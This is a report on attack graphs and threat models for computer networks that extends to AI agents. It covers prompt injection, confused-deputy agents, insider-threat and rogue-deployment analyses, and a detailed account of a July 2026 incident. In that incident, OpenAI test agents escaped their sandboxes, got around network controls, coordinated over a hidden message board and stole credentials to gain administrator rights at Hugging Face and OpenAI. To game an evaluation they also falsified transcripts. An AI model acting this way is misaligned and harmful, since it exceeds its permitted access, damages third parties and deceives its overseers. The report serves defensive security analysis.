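Suppose an attacker can reach the payroll records directly with an average of 10 hours' work. The company then adds a file server that takes 1 hour to break into, and from there the records take another 20 hours. The first success now comes after an average of 0.91 hours, and ten times out of eleven it is at the file server. The average totals are:

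| Attacker | Before the file server | After the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 10 hours | 19.1 hours |
| With memory | 10 hours | 7.0 hours |

The attacker without memory gets into the file server and forgets the quicker direct route. In this model, giving attackers another way in makes the records look almost twice as safe. The attacker with memory continues on both routes, so the extra one can only help the attacker. This is much closer to how a competent person would behave, but harder to calculate, because the program must track every set of positions the attacker might hold, and there can be up to 2ⁿ sets for n positions.

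Other researchers have used simpler measures, such as the length of the shortest route, the number of routes or their average length. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that most of these ignore how difficult each flaw is to exploit and how the routes depend on one another. The average length can also mislead, as the model of an attacker without memory can, because adding a long route raises the average without making any short route harder.

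### k-zero-day safety

Nobody can look up a severity score for a flaw that nobody has found. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) therefore proposed counting such flaws without estimating how likely each one is. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, later refined the measure and tried it on example networks. For a given target,

k = the smallest number of different unknown flaws that any successful attack requires.

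An attacker needs at least k unknown flaws to reach the target, so none are needed if k is 0, and one isn't enough if k is 2. A higher k is better because an attacker is less likely to have several usable unknown flaws at once than just one. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of having each flaw, the chance of having a particular two would be 1 in 10,000. The measure doesn't depend on any such probability, however.

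In the S-M-K-T example, suppose a, b and c each need a different unknown flaw and d needs none. The direct route uses a and b, and the backup route uses a, d and c. Both routes need two flaws, so k is 2. If the same flaw works for a and b, perhaps because the file server and the payroll system run the same software, the direct route needs only one flaw and k falls to 1. The backup route still needs two, but k is the number for the route that needs the fewest.

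A conventional attack graph would rate the network as equally secure in both cases, because no known flaws lead to the records. Wang and colleagues describe a similar network where two machines run the same remote-login software, so one unknown flaw in it would let an attacker through both. Restricting who can contact the first machine's login service raises k, the number of different unknown flaws an attacker needs, from 1 to 2.

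Some of their other results are less obvious. Using different software on three web servers had no effect on k in one network, because an attacker needed to get through only one of them. In another, k was 2 and the company wanted to add a backup of its most important server:

- In one location, the backup left k unchanged, because the flaw that compromised the original would also compromise the copy.
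- In a second location, it reduced k to 1. The backup was within reach of a machine with a known flaw, and the firewall now let it connect to the original.
- In a third location, an attacker who wanted control of both servers needed three unknown flaws.

Finding k exactly is NP-hard, but an administrator often only needs to check whether k is at least some small fixed number, which takes polynomial time. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes someone has already generated a complete attack graph.

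The measure treats all unknown flaws as equally likely, although some software is much better tested than others. It is also unclear how high k should be. Wang and colleagues point out that Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days, so even a k of 3 would not have ruled out such an attacker. They suggest requiring a higher k when more unknown flaws are in circulation. This suggestion matters more now that AI systems can find new flaws themselves.

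An analyst can model an insider by adding the insider's access to the attacker's starting position, which usually lowers k. But if the analyst assumes an insider on every machine, k is 0 for every network and no improvement can raise it. Wang and colleagues call this the safest but least helpful assumption. To get a useful answer, the analyst has to decide which accounts might be hostile.

### Tests against real attacks

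A model can be mathematically consistent and still make poor predictions. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier test of an attack-graph program against observed attacks.

One experiment used a cyber range with 199 target machines in eight fictitious organisations. Scripts simulated the employees, following patterns taken from records of 17 real computer users, and clicked every link and opened every attachment they received by email. A commercial scanner searched the machines for known flaws. MulVAL then used the results to work out which machines an attacker on the internet could fully control, and found 495,360 attack paths.

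Two teams of security specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks. They used only publicly available tools and publicly known attacks. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not | Success rate |
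|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers took machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise at more than three times the rate of those it had classed as possible. An administrator who used the results to decide which machines to protect would have done worse than one who chose at random.

The 74 machines in the top row are weak evidence against MulVAL, because another team might have succeeded. The two teams had two days, and they sometimes scanned a machine and found nothing they thought worth trying. MulVAL clearly failed on the 34 machines it classed as impossible to compromise, because a single successful attack disproves such a prediction.

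Sommestad and Sandström traced these 34 errors to two causes. The scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used on each machine. When they added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more. For the other 27, it predicted that an attacker could run programs but not gain full control, because it assumed that attacks over the network give only limited rights.

After the researchers corrected this as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes (39, according to the paper's conclusion). It also captured all 40 when they accepted any level of control as a correct prediction, but it then classed the vast majority of the untouched machines as possible too, which made its list of little use for deciding what to fix first.

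One flaw that the scanner missed accounted for 24 of the 40 compromised machines. The results therefore reflect a few repeated mistakes more than dozens of separate ones, and a different scanner or set of machines could have produced quite different percentages. Sommestad and Sandström doubt that another scanner would have helped much, because an earlier comparison found no significant difference between the scanner they used and the one MulVAL's makers recommend. They also cite research showing that scanners find only about half of the flaws in a network.

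They partly accepted the objection that they had tested the scanner rather than the attack graphs, but replied that researchers promote attack graphs as useful precisely because a program can build them from scanner results. Another objection was that the machines were unrealistically vulnerable, since some had gone without updates for a decade. But this should have made prediction easier, because the flaws were so well known.

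The test checked whether MulVAL could tell possible attacks from impossible ones, not whether anyone's probabilities were accurate. To test the probabilities, researchers would need to take many machines with a predicted risk of, say, 0.38 and check whether about 38% of them were compromised. Severity scores have some indirect support. Wang and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson that found a correlation between CVSS-based measures and the time attackers took to compromise a system. A correlation could help an administrator rank machines, but it wouldn't show that a score of 4 out of 10 means a probability of 0.4.

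Researchers have also tested programs against expert opinion. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a Turing test of a probabilistic modelling language, using a model of an industrial control system. In this kind of test, a program does well if its answers can pass for a person's, so it could pass while making the same mistakes as the experts.

Better tests need detailed records of the attacks and the networks, including every machine's configuration, the firewall rules and the access policies. Wang and colleagues had tried k-zero-day safety only on examples, and they named the shortage of such data as the main obstacle to evaluating it. Sommestad and Sandström thought ranking attack paths by probability might improve the predictions, but they recommended first correcting how the programs decide what rights each flaw gives an attacker.

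## AI agents in published attack graphs and threat models

An AI agent can be the attacker or a weak point that an attacker exploits. Suppose an assistant reads an employee's email and drafts replies. A stranger emails it instructions to send back confidential messages, and it obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means that the agent follows commands in text it was only supposed to read. Here the stranger is the attacker, and the agent is a weak point in the company's defences, much like a server with a known flaw. But if the assistant is misaligned and passes on the confidential messages without anyone instructing it to, the agent itself is the attacker.

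An attack graph for an outside attacker who manipulates a company's AI agent starts outside the company and must include a step in which the attacker gains influence over the agent. A misaligned agent doesn't need that step, because its graph starts at its own account, with every permission the company has given it. Filtering incoming email could therefore block the outside attacker's route without affecting the misaligned agent's.

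Most published attack graphs model an outside attacker. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, uses a "causal threat graph" to trace how attacks spread through a system. Its attackers include someone who controls material the agent reads and someone who tampers with software the agent depends on. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* used MulVAL to guide language models through hacking challenges, in which the agents attack because a tester has told them to. The same paper mentions EntaiLLM, which lets a language model follow its own attack plan only if a graph of established facts supports the plan.

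No published work appears to apply a full attack graph to a misaligned agent inside a company, with the agent's own access as the starting position. The closest work either uses graphs to model agents that someone else manipulates or studies misaligned agents without graphs. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) catalogues techniques that a hostile internal AI might use, which could serve as steps in such a graph. Its catalogue, like the ATT&CK one it builds on, doesn't describe any particular company's network.

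### ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates attack graphs for applications in which several AI agents work together. The program extends MulVAL, which derives attacks from facts about a network and a set of general rules, so that agents take the place of machines. An analyst describes the agents and their connections, and the program looks up known weaknesses in each agent's language model and generates the graph.

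| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | An agent that receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent` | An agent that gives the final answer or takes the final action |
| `execCode` | A tool that an agent can use |
| `hacl` | A direct channel from one agent to another |
| `dataFlow` | An indirect channel, such as shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | Contact between an agent and an outside service |
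| `llmEngine` | The language model an agent runs on |
| `vulExists` | A known weakness of that model |
| `missingGuardrail` | A safeguard the agent lacks, such as a filter on incoming text |

Some of these names come from MulVAL but have new meanings. In MulVAL, `hacl` is a permitted connection between two machines. In ATAG, it is a channel between two agents, which may be short-term memory, long-term memory or one agent's output passed directly to the next. Long-term memory persists between runs, so text planted by an outsider could affect a different task later. MulVAL uses `execCode` to record that an attacker can run programs on a machine, an ability the attacker usually has to gain. ATAG uses it for a tool the agent has from the start.

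Gandhi and colleagues give nine rules, three for an attack that spreads misinformation and six for one that leaks data. Most of them have roughly this form:

compromised(A) ∧ sends(A, B) ∧ weak(model of B) ⇒ compromised(B).

If an attacker has influenced agent A, A sends data to agent B, and B's language model has a suitable weakness, then the attacker can influence B too, which is lateral movement between agents. This simplifies the actual rules, which name specific weaknesses and results. Some also add conditions, such as contact with a mail server.

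#### The vulnerability database

MulVAL could draw on public databases of software flaws, but no equivalent existed for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own attacks. Each record gives the model version, the kind of tool the model had, the type of harm and, where available, the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, one attack on a version of Llama 3 succeeded 64% of the time.

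A measured success rate is better evidence of likelihood than the severity scores that earlier researchers converted into probabilities, but a rate from one model version in one experiment may not apply to the next version. If the database has no record for a new model, ATAG has no weakness to put in the graph, so an untested agent can look safer than a thoroughly tested one.

The program uses the success rates to rank attack paths. It multiplies the scores of everything a step requires and, when several steps lead to the same result, keeps only the highest score. This makes the score too low when an attacker could try more than one route. Multiplying can also make the score too low when agents share a model. Three independent steps with a 50% chance each will all succeed 12.5% of the time, but if success at the first step guarantees success at the other two, all three will succeed 50% of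 the time. All the agents in ATAG's case studies ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are safer to use for comparing routes than as probabilities.

#### The case studies

One case study was a trip planner with three agents that choose a city, research it and write the itinerary, in that order. An outside attacker got their own website into the research, and the finished itinerary sent the traveller to a dangerous place. The attack graph has only 18 nodes: twelve facts, three rule applications and three results.

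The other was an email responder, in which a coordinating agent assigned work to four specialist agents. An attacker who could only send emails first learned how the agents were set up, then received a reply containing sensitive details from the victim's inbox. The drafting agent had legitimate permission to search the inbox and send replies, and it acted as a confused deputy by using that permission for the attacker's purposes.

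ATAG reproduced both attacks, which Gandhi and colleagues regard as validation of the method. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the rules with these two attacks in mind. The case studies show that MulVAL can express attacks on groups of agents. Testing whether ATAG can predict attacks would require comparing its graphs with the results of independent attackers, as Sommestad and Sandström did for MulVAL.

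Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications, a bigger database and automatic countermeasures to future work. Application size could be a serious obstacle because ATAG lists every attack path separately. The first version of MulVAL did the same and ran into exponential growth on a network of 20 machines.

ATAG's nine rules also don't cover an agent that is misaligned from the start. MulVAL's rules have a variable for the attacker, so an analyst can place the attacker on any machine, but ATAG's rules have none. Every ATAG attack chain begins with text that reaches an agent without an input filter. If the trip planner had that filter but its research agent started recommending dangerous places of its own accord, ATAG would find no path to a harmful itinerary. None of the rules uses the list of an agent's tools, although those tools would be a large part of a misaligned agent's starting position.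 The paper mentions misalignment only as something an outsider might cause "via crafted inputs". Gandhi and colleagues did not write rules for an agent that is hostile from the start, although an analyst could add them.

### BloodHound's map of Microsoft agents

The commercial edition of BloodHound, the program that draws identity graphs, has included a model of Microsoft's AI agents since July 2026. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* is the main description of it, written by Shamir (2026), head of research and development at SpecterOps, which sells that edition. Entra is Microsoft's cloud service for managing accounts. The article is partly an advertisement and does not report how many dangerous paths the extension has found in real companies.

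The problem it addresses is that the person who uses an agent and the identity the agent acts under can be different. An employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them, can let it connect to other services with the employee's own credentials. A colleague with few rights may then use the agent to reach data that only its maker can open:

colleague → agent → agent's maker → sensitive cloud data

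As in the payroll example, each arrow can be reasonable by itself. Shamir also describes agents that anyone with a link can use without logging in, which would put an anonymous user at the start of the same path.

The extension's nodes include agents, agent identities, automated workflows and the connections they use. Its main types of edge are:

| From | To | Why there is an edge |
|---|---|---|
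| Person | Agent | The person may use, own or administer it |
| Agent | Account | The agent acts with that account's credentials |
| Blueprint | Agent identity | The blueprint is a template that controls the identities made from it |
| Agent identity | Service account | They are the same identity in two parts of Microsoft's system |
| Agent or workflow | Workflow | One can start the other |

The link between agent identities and service accounts is the most useful because it connects the agents to BloodHound's existing map. An analyst can follow a path through an agent to the cloud roles and resources beyond it. An intruder who controls one blueprint might gain several identities at once, each with different rights.

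Some edges represent only partial control. A colleague who can use an agent can only make requests, which the agent may refuse or lack the tools to carry out. A path through an agent therefore shows the most a colleague might obtain. Tymshare's compiler raised the same difficulty for identity graphs. Someone who can edit the agent's instructions and tools has much more control over what it does with its maker's credentials.

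BloodHound draws the edge from an agent to another account only when the data confirm that the agent doesn't use the caller's identity. It leaves out relationships that SpecterOps can't yet collect reliably, including who shares a connection, and doesn't yet cover agents in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its edges are defensible. Leaving out uncertain edges reduces false alarms, but it also makes the absence of a path poor evidence that an agent can't reach something.

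Shamir's attackers are people who use, edit or own agents, and intruders who have taken control of one. The same edges would matter if the agent were misaligned, but the path would be shorter, from the agent to its maker's account and then to the data. A company might respond to the colleague's path by withdrawing the colleague's right to use the agent, but this would leave the agent's own path open. Giving the agent a less powerful account would close both paths.

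### The AI Security Priorities agenda

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which security projects deserve the most attention. They recommend modeling the threat of an AI system attacking the infrastructure that hosts it, and ranked this project fifth among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

They began with five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated the importance of each project. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted existing work on each topic. The formula was:

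cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

The formula favours neglected work that takes little effort. A public collection of AI security resources came first with an importance score of 8.75. Threat modelling scored 29.13 for importance, more than three times as much, but ranked sixth by cost-effectiveness score because its combined score for effort and existing work was about twelve times as high. Gekker and colleagues left one higher-scoring project out of the published ten because it was already on their separate list of the most important priorities.

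One expert's rating could substantially change a project's importance score. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5 and could skip some. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The threat-modelling project's average of 29.13 is possible only if eight people rated it and gave it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. If one of the 4s had been a 5, the average would have been about 40 and the project would have ranked sixth for importance instead of missing the top ten. Its exact rank therefore means little, but the result is reasonable evidence that several informed people consider the topic worth pursuing.

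Some of the contributors also have a commercial interest. Irregular, the company that led the work with the research institute RAND, sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

The project's definition assumes that an attacker directs the AI system, though the attacker could be another AI system. Gekker and colleagues add that most of the work would also help if a model began attacking without direction. They cite research by Irregular in which agents with harmless tasks exploited flaws and disabled defences when something blocked their progress, though nobody had told them to attack.

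They ask for four kinds of work:

- a catalogue of the ways an AI agent could attack infrastructure, including what agents can do that people can't, and the reverse;
- threat models for different attackers and for different organisations, such as AI developers, government agencies and ordinary companies;
- exercises in controlled environments, including ones where hostile agents try to compromise legitimate agents;
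- standard tests of how easily agents turn to offensive behaviour, either through manipulation or under pressure to finish a task.

None of these is an attack graph. The catalogue could supply types of attack steps for one, since Gekker and colleagues want it to record how the agent gains access and what the attack achieves.

### Insiders and outsiders

*AI Security Priorities* draws on a 2025 argument by one of its contributors, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that AI systems inside a company combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats.

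Companies usually defend against misuse by users and by engineers in different ways. A social network has a huge number of users, so it gives them narrow access and enforces the limits automatically. For example, nothing a user types should open another person's private messages. Its engineers need much wider access, but there are far fewer of them, so colleagues can review their work and managers can dismiss anyone who abuses that access. AI agents may need as much access as engineers but be too numerous and too fast for people to review their work.

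#### Access

An agent given an account fits the usual definition of an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, defines an insider as a person trusted with legitimate access and argues that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They focus on government agencies and point out that many existing insider-risk rules cover only persons or personnel.

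How much access agents need is less certain. A company could divide the work, as it does among employees, so that one agent writes and tests code and another approves it. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving an agent short-lived permissions for each task instead of all the rights of the user who assigned it. But every division adds delay, and a company that uses agents for speed has a reason to let one agent do the whole job. An attack graph would show how much a division limits an agent's reach, since an agent with narrow permissions can still reach other systems through a long chain of indirect access.

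#### Numbers and collusion

The comparison with human insiders is weakest when one agent checks another. According to Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, it is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. If 1% were spies and the company chose reviewers at random, another spy would review a spy's work about one time in a hundred. But if a model is misaligned in one job, copies of it may well be misaligned in others, including reviewing.

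Gekker and colleagues warn that agents with similar training are likely to share blind spots and make the same mistakes. An attack graph can show a step that needs two approvals as a step with two requirements. If two copies of one model give those approvals, treating them as independent obstacles could make the step look much harder than it is, even if the copies don't conspire.

#### Secrecy and physical access

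In other ways, an AI agent is easier to guard against than a spy. Employees can plan at home, use the internet privately and meet people from a foreign government, but a company can often control what its agents read and whether they communicate with one another. It can also erase an agent's memory and test it again in a slightly different situation. Catching one misaligned agent can reveal a great deal about every copy, whereas other spies may remain hidden after one is caught.

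Human spies can tamper with hardware, while an AI agent would have to persuade a person to do so. But agents take far more actions than people, so they have more places to hide a few harmful ones, and a developer may not know everything its model can do. Redwood Research roughly guesses that there is an 80% chance that spies will appear before AI makes human workers obsolete, and a 25% chance that models that deliberately deceive their developers will. It considers such models more worrying than spies if they do appear.

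"Functionally indistinguishable" therefore fairly describes the harm, since a leak has the same effect whoever causes it, but it is a poor description of what the attacker can do before the leak. Pistillo and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending tests and monitoring specific to AI models. They also caution that misbehaviour in an artificial experiment doesn't prove that a model will misbehave in real use.

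*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that lists of threats sorted by attack type misclassify misaligned agents, which it calls the "agentic insider threat", because there is no external adversary. The survey records the adversary's position as "None". That entry describes the threat's origin, which is training. In an attack graph, the position would be the agent's account and everything the account can use.

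The survey also claims that no pre-deployment test can detect such an agent. This follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly during testing. Tests can still expose misaligned agents that hide their behaviour less well.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of misaligned agents in real companies. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

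METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as Delaney and colleagues do in their proposal for risk reports.

It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change as models improved, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

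METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On difficult tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power, so the evidence for motive comes mostly from agents that were trying too hard to complete their work.

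An attack graph could help most in assessing opportunity. A rogue deployment needs at least a computer to run on and the right to start programs there. A graph could show whether an agent's account leads to those rights, and which permissions the company would have to remove to prevent it. It could also help assess means more precisely by identifying the steps an agent must be able to carry out. It couldn't help assess motive, because the routes are the same whatever the agent wants.

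An agent's opportunity depends only partly on the routes open to it. It might have a route that it couldn't take without being noticed, so the graph would also need to represent monitoring, as Sheyner's state graphs did with intrusion alarms. A monotone graph wouldn't help judge whether a rogue deployment could survive a shutdown, because in such a graph an attacker never loses a right it has gained.

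METR acknowledges that any of the participating companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. The companies could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. But the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its conclusions. The assessment came before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which METR later investigated.

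### Reporting risk from internal use

METR's study was voluntary, but the law now requires some reporting. Delaney and colleagues explain that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to protect against models committing sabotage or copying themselves to outside systems. Because these rules leave developers a lot of freedom over what to include, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format, with three headings taken from METR.

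Most of the information needed for an attack graph falls under opportunity. A developer would report whether its models can run commands or change code, and with what privileges. It would also report whether they can increase their own access, how much of their code goes into live systems without human review, and how the company divides its network. Delaney and colleagues want developers to test these defences using a model with the same access it has in everyday use. If a breach occurs despite defences that looked adequate in writing, they think readers should trust the written assurances less.

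The format doesn't require an attack graph, and a list of permissions may not show what those permissions allow in combination. Suppose an agent can edit a configuration file, and the company later gives it a tool that starts the build system. The build system reads that file and can install software on live servers, so the two permissions together may give the agent a path to those servers.

Under the proposed format, a developer would submit a new report within 14 days if a more capable model or a serious incident undermined its earlier safety argument. Adding one tool to a system it had already assessed would normally count as a minor change. Delaney and colleagues recognise that minor changes can add up to a much riskier system, and rely on a report every three months to catch this. In the example, the agent could have had a path to the live servers for most of the three months between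 reports.

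## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and gained administrator rights in the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. Both companies published accounts of the agents' route, and three outside researchers studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, which makes this the best-documented case of agents moving through real company systems. Analysts can use these records to compare what the agents did with what an attack graph could have shown beforehand, though only in hindsight.

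### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The agents also ran without those products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. They worked in isolated environments (sandboxes) with no direct internet connection.

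Each task required an agent to attack a target program through one specified flaw, and the instructions ruled out any other approach. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that they were after the test solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents already knew how to produce valid answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.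 This account is probably more accurate because it draws on the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had only logs of their actions.

The agents were trying to pass an evaluation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

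The missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. But a lower attack rate doesn't limit what an agent can reach when it does attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. With that many agents, at least one is likely to attempt an attack even if attempts are rare, and an agent that succeeds can tell the others.

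### The route to Hugging Face

The sandboxes let agents connect to a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Unlike the agents, this service had direct internet access. On 8 July, agents began reaching public websites through it. The next day, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent got around them by exploiting the package service. The agents also used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

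Once on the internet, agents took control of a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was unaffected. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The credentials allowed the agents to upload data as the accounts' owners.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on machines called production workers. On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in this processing to move from the user accounts to the workers. They first obtained internal credentials, then at 16:07 UTC an agent ran its own command on a worker.

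The agents then gained further rights by privilege escalation and lateral movement. One gained full control of the machine that a worker ran on. Another used a worker's service account to read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. Around midnight, this gave it an administrator's view of one cluster. Early on 12 July, agents were creating programs with high privileges in other clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

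By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used stolen credentials to join Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass the protections around its source code. One agent proposed a change to that code, but nobody merged it.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, according to the summary of its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Their rights would probably have let them take far more.

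One agent obtained temporary credentials for the machine that a worker ran on and could read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for a wider listing and for stored secrets. Agents with other credentials got further, so the outcome depended on which account an agent had reached as well as which machine.

### Activity inside OpenAI

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Starting on 9 July, one agent tampered with a stored copy of test software in the package service, apparently to make its task easier. OpenAI found no sign that any other job ran the altered copy.

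The more serious activity came on 19 July, when agents escaped from the package service to the machine it ran on, moved laterally through the connected environment and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They also read 956 secrets from a store of company credentials.

OpenAI says that none of this was part of the chain that led to Hugging Face or contributed to it. The dates support this for the activity on 19 July, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier. For the activity from 9 July, the only evidence available to outsiders is OpenAI's statement.

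On 19 July, however, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights there. An analyst who modelled this second group as starting with only the rights OpenAI had assigned to it would have missed this step.

### What the defenders saw

| Date | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
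| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed under heavy use, and staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
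| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its production systems | It shut the intruder out, then rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

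The responders on 27 June had found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The July intrusion depended on both. Treating the alert as evidence that the sandbox didn't contain the agents might have prevented the intrusion. Stopping that run might not have, because the intrusion came from new runs that started on or after 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the messages between agents.

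Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed its runs believing it had fixed the problem, but agents had a new message board within two days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was involved. It had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections among them. When staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used a model with downloadable weights instead.

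The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team discovered the activity internally, but the 19 July alert concerned the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI.

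### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, and how the agents reasoned and worked together. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

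The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. The researchers also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their work therefore does not independently support OpenAI's account of its alerts or its claim that the attacks on its own systems were separate.

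| Group | Approximate number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched by OpenAI in these experiments | Tens of thousands |
| Took part in the message board | 1,200 |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 |

Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined the attack. This figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because most of those OpenAI launched were never active on the board. It suggests that the main obstacle for an agent was finding the others, and that few declined to join once they had.

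The researchers estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some records were unreliable because agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. There was also far too much data for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them, a particular concern because it had taken part in the attack. They are less certain of their understanding of this incident than they would be of a simpler one.

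METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, which the researchers estimate cost roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they note.

### What a graph could have contained

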